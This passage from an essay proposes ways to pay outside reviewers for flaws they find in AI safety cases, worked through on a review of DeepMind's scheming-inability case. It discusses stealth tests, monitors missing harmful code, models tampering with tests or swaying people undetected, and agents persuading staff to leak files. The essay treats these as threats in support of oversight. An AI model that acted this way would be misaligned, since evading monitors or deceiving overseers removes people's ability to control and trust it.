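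Cantina's *Scoring System*, from another contest platform, divides the full points by 1 + 0.8 × (n − 1). This is kinder to honest duplicates, but the total grows slightly with each finder, so even a lone finder gains from a second account. (Another page of the same documentation, Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, still gives the 4.5 and 2.7 of the older formula.)

Drastic Watermelon (2025) worked through many more combinations in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*. With the 0.9 factor, anyone who submitted a finding between two and six times came out ahead whenever at least one other person had found it. With 0.85, this held only for two or three submissions, and the largest possible gain was nearly halved. The main protection for honest participants is that a cheat usually doesn't know whether anyone else has found the flaw. Some contests reveal this by judging submissions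 while the contest is still open. Someone who learns that three people, including her, have reported a flaw can add two more copies and raise her points from 2.7 to 3.9.

A smaller factor, r, would remove the temptation to open a second account. With one other finder, an honest person gets r ÷ 2 of the full 10 shares, and a person with two accounts gets 2 × r² ÷ 3. The second account stops paying when r is 0.75 or less, and this threshold falls towards 0.5 as the number of other finders grows. At 0.5, no number of extra accounts pays, but two honest finders get only 2.5 shares each instead of the 5 they would get from an equal split, so they lose half their reward to deter a few dishonest reviewers.

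Checking identities seems a better solution. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026. A reviewer could still pass her finding to a friend, but the friend would have to be a real person willing to lie, and neither could be sure the trick would pay if the duplicate counts stay secret.

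A scheme for defeaters could combine the two approaches. Everyone who submits the same defeater within, say, two weeks would share the full price equally. The adjudicator would then tell reviewers which defeaters had been submitted, and later reports of them would earn nothing. Reviewers would have time to prepare proper evidence, and they wouldn't spend a month on a defeater that someone else had already reported. If the model is already in use and the defeater calls for urgent action, paying only the first finder makes more sense. To encourage prompt reports, Code4rena makes a similar exception for "live criticals", where only submissions that meet special conditions are eligible.

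Duplicates will probably become more common as reviewers use the same few language models to look for doubts. Ng reports that Immunefi has introduced a tool that can warn researchers about a duplicate before they submit it. The warning saves work, but a reviewer of a safety case could also use such a tool to discover what others had found, by entering one guess after another. In October, the developers of Firedancer, software for running the Solana cryptocurrency network, took the harsher approach of requiring researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate. For safety cases, this would punish reviewers for repeating findings they had no way to check. A reviewer should lose her deposit over a duplicate only if the defeater was already on a list she could read.

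### Findings that work only together

Suppose one reviewer proves that DeepMind's tests of stealth are worthless, and another proves the same about its tests of situational awareness. Neither finding defeats the safety case alone, because the other set of tests still supports it. Together, the two findings leave the case with no evidence that Gemini lacks either ability.

If the developer paid for the damage each finding does alone, neither reviewer would earn the critical price, because the case fails only when the two findings are combined. The developer could instead pay for what each finding adds to the other. But since the case survives if either finding is removed, both would earn the full price, and the developer would owe $50,000 twice for one broken case.

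Suppose two reviewers independently find the same log of the coding agent fetching a public web page. Either report is enough to disprove the claim, so neither adds anything to a final set that already contains the other. If reviewers are paid only for what their reports add, neither would earn anything.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953. Imagine that the findings arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds to those already there. Then do the same for every possible order of arrival and take the average:

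share of a finding = average, over all orders, of [value with it − value just before it]

Two findings can arrive in two orders. If they work only together, whichever arrives second adds the whole $50,000. Each is second in one of the two orders, so each one's share is $25,000. If either is enough alone, whichever arrives first adds the whole $50,000, and each share is again $25,000. Under this method, the shares always add up to the full $50,000.

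Findings can also do some damage separately and much more together. In the pricing example with two independent lines of argument, damaging one line lowered the probability of the top claim by 0.04, and damaging both lowered it by 0.24. Each finding would therefore lower the probability by 0.04 if it arrived first and by a further 0.20 if it arrived second, so each is worth the average, 0.12.

With three reviewers, the method begins to give answers that a simple split would miss. Suppose Alice alone undermines the tests of stealth, while Ben and Carol both find the same flaw in the tests of situational awareness. The case fails once Alice's finding and either of the others are in. There are six possible orders:

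| Order of arrival | Whose finding completes the defeat |
|---|---|
| Alice, Ben, Carol | Ben |
| Alice, Carol, Ben | Carol |
| Ben, Alice, Carol | Alice |
| Ben, Carol, Alice | Alice |
| Carol, Alice, Ben | Alice |
| Carol, Ben, Alice | Alice |

Alice earns four-sixths of the reward, about $33,300, and Ben and Carol earn about $8,300 each. That seems fair, because nobody else found Alice's half, while Ben and Carol both found the other half and only one of them was needed.

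A reviewer could still cheat by splitting a finding. If Alice and Ben each hold one necessary half of a finding, each earns $25,000. If Ben splits his half into two necessary pieces and submits them under two names, each of the three pieces earns a third of the payment, and Ben collects about $33,300. The calculation therefore has to treat everything from one person as a single finding, which again depends on checking identities.

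Shapley values should be used to split a reward only within one defeater, or between findings that defeat the argument only in combination. Suppose one reviewer shows that the coding agent can reach the internet and another shows that the monitor misses harmful code. Either finding breaks the case, so a Shapley calculation based on whether the case is broken would make the reviewers share one reward. But the developer has to repair both flaws, so it should pay a separate reward for each finding.

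### Part of a defeater

Sometimes one reviewer finds only part of what another finds. For example, one might show that the coding agent can persuade staff to email out files from a single test project, and another that it can persuade them to send any file, including customer records. Locking the test project answers only the first defeater, while filtering all outgoing files answers both. A defeater is a partial finding when a repair for another defeater also answers it, but its own repair does not answer the other.

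Sherlock's contest rules gave no partial credit. A report counted as a duplicate only if it identified the root cause, a valid path to harm and at least a medium impact. If it did, it received the highest severity that anyone in its group of duplicates had shown. This spared judges from grading each report separately, but someone who proved a modest problem could be paid for a more severe one that another reviewer had proved.

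Code4rena lets judges give partial credit, typically 25%, 50% or 75%, to someone who misses the root cause or the worst consequence. A partial report still counts toward the number of submissions, so it can greatly reduce the full finder's reward. If one person gets full credit and another gets 25%, the total drops from 10 shares to 8.5, which the two divide in the ratio 1 to 0.25. The full finder gets 6.8 shares, nearly a third less than she would have received alone, and the partial finder gets 1.7.

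Shapley's method is gentler. It pays each finding the average of what it adds across the possible orders of arrival. Suppose the narrow finding, about the test project, would be worth $8,000 alone, and the broad one, about all files, $50,000. If the broad finding arrives first, it adds $50,000 and the narrow one adds nothing. If the narrow finding arrives first, it adds $8,000 and the broad one adds $42,000. The broad finding therefore earns $46,000 and the narrow one $4,000.

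The method also suggests how to settle the case left open by METR's review of Anthropic's report, where METR asked about training pressure and Anthropic's staff found the evidence. Applied mechanically, it would credit each side with half, because the finding required both the question and the evidence. But the reviewer should receive the whole price, because the developer controls the evidence and ought to disclose it anyway. If the developer could claim half of every finding that depended on its own files, it would profit from keeping them closed.

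The arithmetic is easier than the judgements behind it. For three findings, the panel has to decide how badly each of seven combinations would damage the case (each finding alone, each pair and all three together). For ten findings, there are 1,023 combinations. Panels should therefore use the method for groups of two or three findings, and only place each combination in a severity band. For larger groups, they could split the payment roughly and give written reasons.

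### Doubts the developer already had

Half of the entries in the DeepMind review are marked as already identified by DeepMind. Paying full price for these would reward reviewers for copying from the safety case, but paying nothing would let a developer avoid paying for any doubt it had mentioned, even one it had badly underestimated.

Existing bounty rules can reward a finding that builds on something already known. Under GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, reaching a certain internal service from GitHub's build machines is expected behaviour and earns nothing, but using it to get information from other machines would be eligible. Code4rena generally excludes flaws from earlier audits, although a judge may accept one if the researcher shows a substantially different or more severe attack.

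The DeepMind review contains a similar example. DeepMind had conceded that AI agents might act too fast for human oversight or get weaker oversight than employees do. The reviewers built one of their counter-cases on these concessions. They added that DeepMind never specified what the oversight consists of, that copies of one model may all fail in the same way, and that human overseers tend to trust automated output. These additions gave new reasons to think that DeepMind's own doubts mattered more than it had allowed.

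A reviewer who proves that a listed doubt is more severe than the developer recorded should earn the difference between the prices for the two severities. At the invented prices of $1,000 for a minor doubt and $50,000 for a critical one, she would earn $49,000 for showing that a doubt listed as minor is critical. If the developer recorded no severity, the panel should treat the doubt as minor. DeepMind neither quantified the risk from its listed doubts nor explained why it was acceptable.

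This would also discourage developers from misstating severity. A developer that called every listed doubt critical would never owe a reviewer a difference, but it couldn't claim that its case was ready, since nobody should deploy a system on a case with an open critical defeater. A developer that called them all minor could deploy sooner, but would risk paying for each one it had understated.

A reviewer who shows that the developer's answer to a doubt is wrong has found a new defeater and should get the full price. Otherwise, the developer could easily protect a doubt from criticism by writing it down with a bad answer.

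Developers could also use language models to find easy doubts before paying reviewers. Code4rena once opened each audit with a "bot race", in which automated tools competed for an hour. The organisers shared the best tool's findings with everyone within a day of the start, after which submitting those findings earned nothing. A developer could run several models on its safety case and publish the doubts they generate. But a model can generate thousands of doubts, and a list that long would cover almost anything a reviewer might say. A listed doubt should therefore count as known only if it is as specific as a paid submission must be.

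### A sealed and dated register

A public list settles most disputes about prior knowledge, because reviewers can read it before they start. But some doubts can't go on it, such as an unrepaired hole in the monitor that an attacker could use. A developer could then reject a good finding by saying its engineers had known about it for months. Immunefi forbids projects to call a report known or a duplicate "without clear evidence". Under the terms of a bounty it hosts, Immunefi itself will provide the proof.

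A sealed register could supply that proof. Before the review opens, the developer lists all its private known issues in one file, runs the file through a hash function and publishes the result with the date. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same one. The hash also doesn't reveal what the file contains. If the developer later says it already knew about a finding, it gives the adjudicator the file, and the adjudicator checks that the hash matches and that the file lists the finding.

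Several details matter:

- The file needs a long random string in it. Without one, an outsider could guess the wording of a short file and check each guess against the fingerprint.
- The developer may register only one file per review. If it could publish ten fingerprints, it could prepare ten different lists and open whichever suited it.
- Reviewers send their submissions to the adjudicator, who dates them before the developer sees them. The developer may add entries during the review under a new dated fingerprint, but they count only against submissions that arrive later.
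- The adjudicator reads the whole file, not just the entry in dispute, to see whether the developer has padded it.

A neutral third party could hold the file instead, which avoids the cryptography but requires everyone to trust that party. Either way, the register proves only that the developer wrote the doubt down by a certain date, not that anyone took it seriously.

Developers also shouldn't use the register to hide doubts that belong in the safety case. The Allen Institute knew that OLMo was unsuitable for legal advice, but the model card didn't tell readers. If a developer could have disclosed a doubt safely and didn't, the reviewer who finds it should receive the full price, because the case misled its readers regardless of what the engineers knew.

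When the secrecy was justified, I would still pay her something, perhaps a quarter of the price. She did the same work as any other successful reviewer and could not have known that the doubt was on the list. The developer also learns from her finding that an outsider can discover the problem, which may be a reason to repair it sooner.

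## What would the scheme have paid for in a published review?

The rules on proof, severity and repetition affect one another, and applying them to a real list of objections is the easiest way to see how. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists 20. The prices and severity ratings below are invented for illustration, so the totals don't predict what a real scheme would pay.

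### Pricing the 20 objections

The prices are the same as in the earlier examples: $1,000 for a minor defeater, $8,000 for a significant one and $50,000 for a critical one. Suppose first that an adjudicator upholds every entry.

An objection that damages only DeepMind's argument about stealth, or only the one about situational awareness, leaves the other intact, so it counts as significant at most. Only one entry, D1.1-3, damages both. It is the objection that the deployment may supply part of each ability, for instance by leaking information into the model's prompt. A model could then be dangerous with stealth and awareness below DeepMind's thresholds, so its failure on both sets of tests would be weak evidence that it is safe.

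| Entry | Objection | Already noted by DeepMind? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1-1 | The top claim covers more than scheming, but the argument doesn't | No | Significant |
| D1.1-1 | Stealth alone could be enough | No | Significant |
| D1.1-2 | Awareness alone could be enough | No | Significant |
| D1.1-3 | The deployment may supply part of both abilities | No | Critical |
| D1.1.2-2 | The deployment may supply information or access that replaces awareness | No | Significant |
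| D1.1.2-3 | The cited papers don't show that experts agree on how much awareness is needed | No | Minor |
| D1.1.1.1-1 | Other superhuman skills could get around oversight | Yes | Significant |
| D1.1.1.1-2 | A model may act too fast for oversight | Yes | Significant |
| D1.1.1.1-3 | A model gets more opportunities than an employee | Yes | Significant |
| D1.1.1.2-1 | DeepMind gives no evidence that oversight works | No | Significant |
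| D1.1.1.3-1 | Models may get weaker oversight than employees | Yes | Significant |
| D1.1.1.3-2 | Economic incentives may weaken oversight | Yes | Significant |
| D1.2.1.1-1 | The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific | Yes | Significant |
| D1.2.1.1-2 | The stealth tests mainly cover the model without its tools | No | Significant |
| D1.2.1.2-1 | Poor stealth results may not mean inability | Yes | Significant |
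| D1.2.1.2-2 | The human results used for comparison are few and noisy | Yes | Minor |
| D1.2.2-2 | DeepMind set the awareness threshold arbitrarily | No | Minor |
| D1.2.2.1-1 | The awareness tests may be too hard or too specific | Yes | Significant |
| D1.2.2.1-2 | The awareness tests are narrow and miss what builds up over several sessions | No | Significant |
| D1.2.2.2-1 | Poor awareness results may not mean inability | Yes | Significant |

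DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20. It had arguably noted an eleventh, because the reviewers' own paper lists "somewhat arbitrary" thresholds among the weaknesses DeepMind acknowledged. That entry is worth only $1,000, so the table follows the reviewers' marking.

The review's four person-months come to about 80 days of work, which would cost $60,000 at an assumed $750 a day.

| Rule | Entries paid | Total | Per day of work |
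|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every entry | 20 | $181,000 | $2,263 |
| Exclude known issues | 10 | $108,000 | $1,350 |
| Exclude known issues and merge entries with the same repair | 9 | $100,000 | $1,250 |

Merging makes little difference because only two pairs of entries share a recommended repair, and one was already known. The other pair, D1.1-1 and D1.1-2, would count separately under the smallest-repair test, so the total would stay at $108,000.

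### How far the totals depend on the invented figures

All three totals are well above $60,000, which suggests that payment per defeater could fund a review like this one. But small changes to the assumptions can reverse that result:

- If the panel rated D1.1-3 as significant, each total would fall by $42,000. The lowest would be $58,000, slightly less than the work cost.
- Suppose the panel insisted on demonstrations or faults it could confirm by reading the case. The four entries about what a deployment might supply, or whether one ability is enough, describe mechanisms that nobody has demonstrated. Without them and the unexplained complaint about the threshold, the new findings would earn $33,000.
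- The panel might judge D1.2.1.1-2 and D1.2.2.1-2 together, since one undermines the stealth tests and the other the awareness tests. As a pair they would be critical, earning $50,000 instead of $16,000, and the total without known issues would rise to $142,000.
- With prices of $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, the three rules would pay $61,000, $33,000 and $30,000.
- At $1,500 a day, the review would cost $120,000, and only the rule that pays for every entry would cover it.

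The severities in the case for the fictional RobotCorp can partly check these ratings. Barrett and colleagues rate as High the objection that tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked. This closely resembles D1.2.1.1-2, which would earn another $42,000 if High meant critical. The noisy human comparison is minor in the table above, but they rate it Moderate, noting that Gemini outscored the people on two of the five tasks. RobotCorp's case has more safeguards, though, so the same flaw might well deserve a higher rating in DeepMind's.

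Excluding known issues cuts the payout much more than merging does under either price list, by 40% at the original prices and 46% at the flatter ones. The actual saving would depend on what reviewers prove about the known issues. DeepMind recorded no severities, so under the rule proposed earlier its listed doubts count as minor. If the team had proved that the nine known issues marked significant really were, it would have earned the difference in price, 9 × $7,000 = $63,000, for a total of $171,000. But these entries mostly just restate DeepMind's doubts, so as written they would earn nothing.

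### Work missing from the list

The 20 entries came from one step of the review, in which two people checked the argument's logic. Much of the team's other work would earn nothing if the developer paid per entry.

The team had to build its own model of the system because DeepMind hadn't provided one. It was unclear whether the safety case covered the AI model alone or also its tools, memory and surrounding software, how much the AI model could do without approval, and how many copies would run. Answering these questions doesn't defeat any claim, but a reviewer can't tell whether a test is relevant until she knows what the company will deploy.

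The reviewers also assessed criticality, meaning how much rigour the decision required. Following practice in the car industry, they asked how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems were exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it once it started. They concluded that severity was high, exposure substantial and control uncertain. For cars or aircraft, a similar result would trigger the strictest requirements, including a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. This conclusion helps a decision-maker judge how much to worry about everything else in the review. But the scheme would have paid nothing for it, because it doesn't challenge any node in DeepMind's argument.

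According to one of the three counter-cases, a company can't justify deploying a dangerous system just by testing the product. It also has to show that test results still apply after each update, that nobody (including the model) has tampered with the testing software, that managers can resist commercial pressure, and that the safety staff are competent. Only the point about commercial pressure appears among the 20 entries. DeepMind's argument has no section on how the company is run, so there was no node for most of these objections to attack.

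Another counter-case uses DeepMind's own results to challenge its reliance on human oversight. In one stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. This result is also missing from the list.

A paid team would have noticed the omission and filed these points as defeaters. The missing argument about management could be an undercutting defeater of the final step to the top claim, and the swayed decisions could be evidence against the claim that oversight works. So a team that knew the rules would probably have earned more than the calculation above shows. The system model and the criticality assessment can't be filed as defeaters, because neither is an objection.

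The scheme also wouldn't have paid for the overall verdict, which is partly favorable to DeepMind. The reviewers judged two of the five stealth tests informative, because a very stealthy model should have done better on them than Gemini did. In one, the model has to carry out a forbidden act and cover its tracks, and in the other it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini isn't reliably stealthy on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. A reviewer paid per defeater earns nothing for finding the sound parts of an argument, but a person deciding whether to deploy Gemini needs to know those as well as the flaws.

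### Why paying for one task draws effort from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why people would put less effort into unpaid work even if everyone agreed it was valuable. They start with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but critics feared they would neglect curiosity and writing in favor of basic skills that are easy to test. The economists cite a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

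Their simplest model concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail. The model has three assumptions:

- An hour spent on one task is equally tiring for the builder as an hour spent on the other.
- He will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.
- The job is worthless to the owner if he pays no attention to detail.

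If the owner pays a bonus for speed, every hour of care costs the builder money, so he spends no time on it and the owner gets a worthless job. If she pays a flat fee, he has no reason to prefer either task and will divide his time as she asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

Reviewers are in a similar position if they are paid for defeaters but not for understanding the system. In the DeepMind review, the reviewers left a few significant doubts from the first reading out of the later analysis for lack of time. One was that DeepMind had tested whether the model *could* scheme but hadn't asked whether it was inclined to. Another was that an argument about the model's inability seemed to depend on human oversight. If two such doubts were worth $8,000 each, a team paid per defeater would have had a strong reason to pursue them and skimp on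 the criticality assessment.

That might not have been a bad trade. Barrett and colleagues later developed the doubt about oversight into one of their main points. They argued that a customer who buys the model doesn't also get DeepMind's oversight, so DeepMind's argument may not apply to the customer's use of it. Paying for each defeater could have brought that point out sooner, but whether that would have been worthwhile depends on the value of the work it displaced.

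Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for milder conflicts between tasks. Leaving out attitudes to risk, it comes to:

best bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the client of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour spent searching for defeaters is worth $150 (B₁) and an hour spent understanding the system is worth $200 (B₂). The best bonus is $150 − 0.5 × $200 = $50 an hour if k is 0.5, and zero if k is 0.75.

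k could also be negative. If understanding the system makes defeaters easier to find, doing more of either task may encourage more of the other. With k at −0.25, the best bonus would be $200, more than the search is worth by itself. The DeepMind review contains hints for and against this. The reviewers said that doing their own analysis gave them a deeper understanding, which should help them find flaws. But they had spotted many of their concerns on the first reading, before doing any modelling. A reviewer paid per defeater could submit those early concerns with some supporting evidence and skip the modelling.

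### What a low count means

If a review produces only two paid defeaters, that may only mean that few people looked, but the developer will be tempted to advertise the low number. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safety case contains a critical flaw. If a careful search that would find such a flaw 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance drops to 17%. If a casual search that would find it only 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance drops only to 47%.

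The reviewers' experience matters too. On the DeepMind team, the people who knew more about AI, its evaluation and safety assurance spotted more problems on first reading. A review that finds nothing may be less reassuring from thirty inexperienced reviewers than from three experts.

A low count can also be a good sign if the developer has already searched hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that the team writing the case look for defeaters first, then experts elsewhere in the company, then outsiders, with the team revising the case after each stage, so outsiders should find less. Publishing the number found at each stage would help readers tell a thorough earlier search from a lack of effort. The counts still wouldn't measure how much the findings matter. The same paper mentions an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental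 launch, and that one finding could justify the whole review.

The best reply to the objection is to publish a record of the search beside the count. For each node, reviewers could state what they checked, how they checked it, how long it took and what they found, even if they found nothing. The Defeater Card would also help, because it has fields for the source of a defeater and the expertise of the people who found it, which Gohar and colleagues intend partly to show how thorough the search was. Counts can also be too high, which is one reason Gohar and colleagues want every defeater to come with a rationale and a severity.

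Duplicates could help to estimate what reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds ten defeaters and another, working separately, finds eight, with four in common. The first team found half of the second team's eight, so it probably found about half of all the defeaters, which implies a total of about 20. Together the teams found 14, which leaves about six that both missed.

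This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to notice the obvious flaws. But it's more informative than the count of 14 alone, and it gives the developer some benefit from paying two people for the same finding.

### Vaguer claims

Developers could also respond to the scheme by writing claims that are harder to refute. Reviewers can test a claim that the monitor "catches at least 95% of harmful code". If the developer changes it to "provides robust protection", a reviewer who gets five of 20 harmful programs past the monitor will have trouble proving the claim false.

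DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" shows how this would work, although no payment was at stake. In another paper, DeepMind said that a self-driving car crash wouldn't count and that the permanent destruction of humanity would, and it left everything in between for society to decide. The CrowdStrike outage falls between the two and counts as severe harm only under the threshold the reviewers chose themselves, so DeepMind could reply that it had meant something worse.

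One remedy is to pay for a vague term as a defeater when the truth of a claim depends on how the term is defined. Barrett and colleagues do something similar when they list "basic situational awareness" as a separate defeater, objecting that such a loose term lets a developer design or interpret tests to get the answer it wants. The DeepMind review, however, lists complaints about undefined terms under departures from the recommended format, not among the 20 defeaters, so a scheme that paid only for listed defeaters would miss them. The reviewers named three such terms, "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness", which would have earned $24,000 at $8,000 each.

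The adjudicator could also interpret ambiguous wording against the developer, as courts often interpret insurance policies against the insurer. The reviewer would state what she took the term to mean, and her counterexample would count if an informed reader could reasonably understand the term that way. DeepMind would then have lost the argument over CrowdStrike unless it had specified a higher threshold in advance. The adjudicator would have to reject strained readings, because otherwise reviewers would look for far-fetched ones that made their counterexamples count.

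Vague wording doesn't always protect a developer, even without these rules. D1-1 arose because DeepMind's top claim didn't mention scheming, which made the case seem to also cover harm without scheming.

I think the harder problem is that a developer could publish less. Reviewers could be paid to attack every assumption it writes down, and the payment rules can't make it publish a safety case at all. The DeepMind reviewers worried that even unpaid criticism might discourage companies from sharing their cases. Pressure to publish would have to come from regulators or customers. Barrett and colleagues argue that companies building products on AI models need the models' developers to state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of railway equipment already do. Customers who need that information have a reason to reject a vague safety case.

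### Combining a fee with a bonus

The fixed fee suggested earlier for an agreed search could instead cover the whole review, including the system model, the criticality assessment and the verdict, with a bonus for each defeater. A $60,000 fee would cover the cost of the DeepMind review. Bonuses at a quarter of the usual prices would add $25,000, with known issues excluded and defeaters that share a repair merged.

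The builder example suggests that a smaller bonus may not work. If reviewers can freely move their time between tasks, even a small bonus will lead them to shift it towards finding defeaters, because their fee is the same however well they do the rest of the review. A smaller bonus helps only if they have some other reason to do the rest well, such as professional pride or the hope of being hired again.

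The developer could instead withhold all bonuses until the team has delivered the other parts of the review. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers often rely on restrictions like this when they can't measure performance well enough to reward it. The contract could require a description of the system, a criticality assessment, a record of what the team checked at every node and a reasoned verdict. It should also require a search for missing steps, since a reviewer could examine every node in DeepMind's argument and never ask how the company manages updates. But an adjudicator can more easily check that a system description exists than judge whether anyone thought hard about it, so a team in a hurry could write two bland pages and return to the work that earns bonuses.

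The bonus could also bias the verdict. Even at the reduced price, a team earns $12,500 for a critical defeater, which gives it a reason to conclude that the case is unsound. That bias may be useful when the team is searching for flaws, but it's bad in someone advising on whether to deploy a model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of how to divide work between two people suggests a better arrangement. They conclude that one person should do the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, and that only the second should have strong incentives. For a safety case, a small team paid a fixed fee, whatever its verdict, could describe the system, assess criticality and weigh the evidence. Other reviewers could use the team's description to search for defeaters at the full prices, without each repeating the groundwork. The team would then take the upheld defeaters into account in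 its verdict.

If the team needed 50 days at $750 a day, it would cost $37,500. Adding $100,000 for the same defeaters as before brings the total to $137,500, compared with $85,000 for a single team with reduced bonuses. Some of the extra cost comes from paying the full price for each defeater to people who receive no fee and risk finding nothing.

Splitting the work also has a drawback that money can't fix. The DeepMind reviewers thought they understood the case better because they had done the analysis themselves, so a team that only reads other people's defeaters may judge them less well. The fixed-fee team should therefore examine the whole argument too, without a bonus for what it finds. It should publish its own defeaters before the others start, so that nobody is paid for copying them. As with the adjudicating panel, the developer shouldn't control who is on the team.
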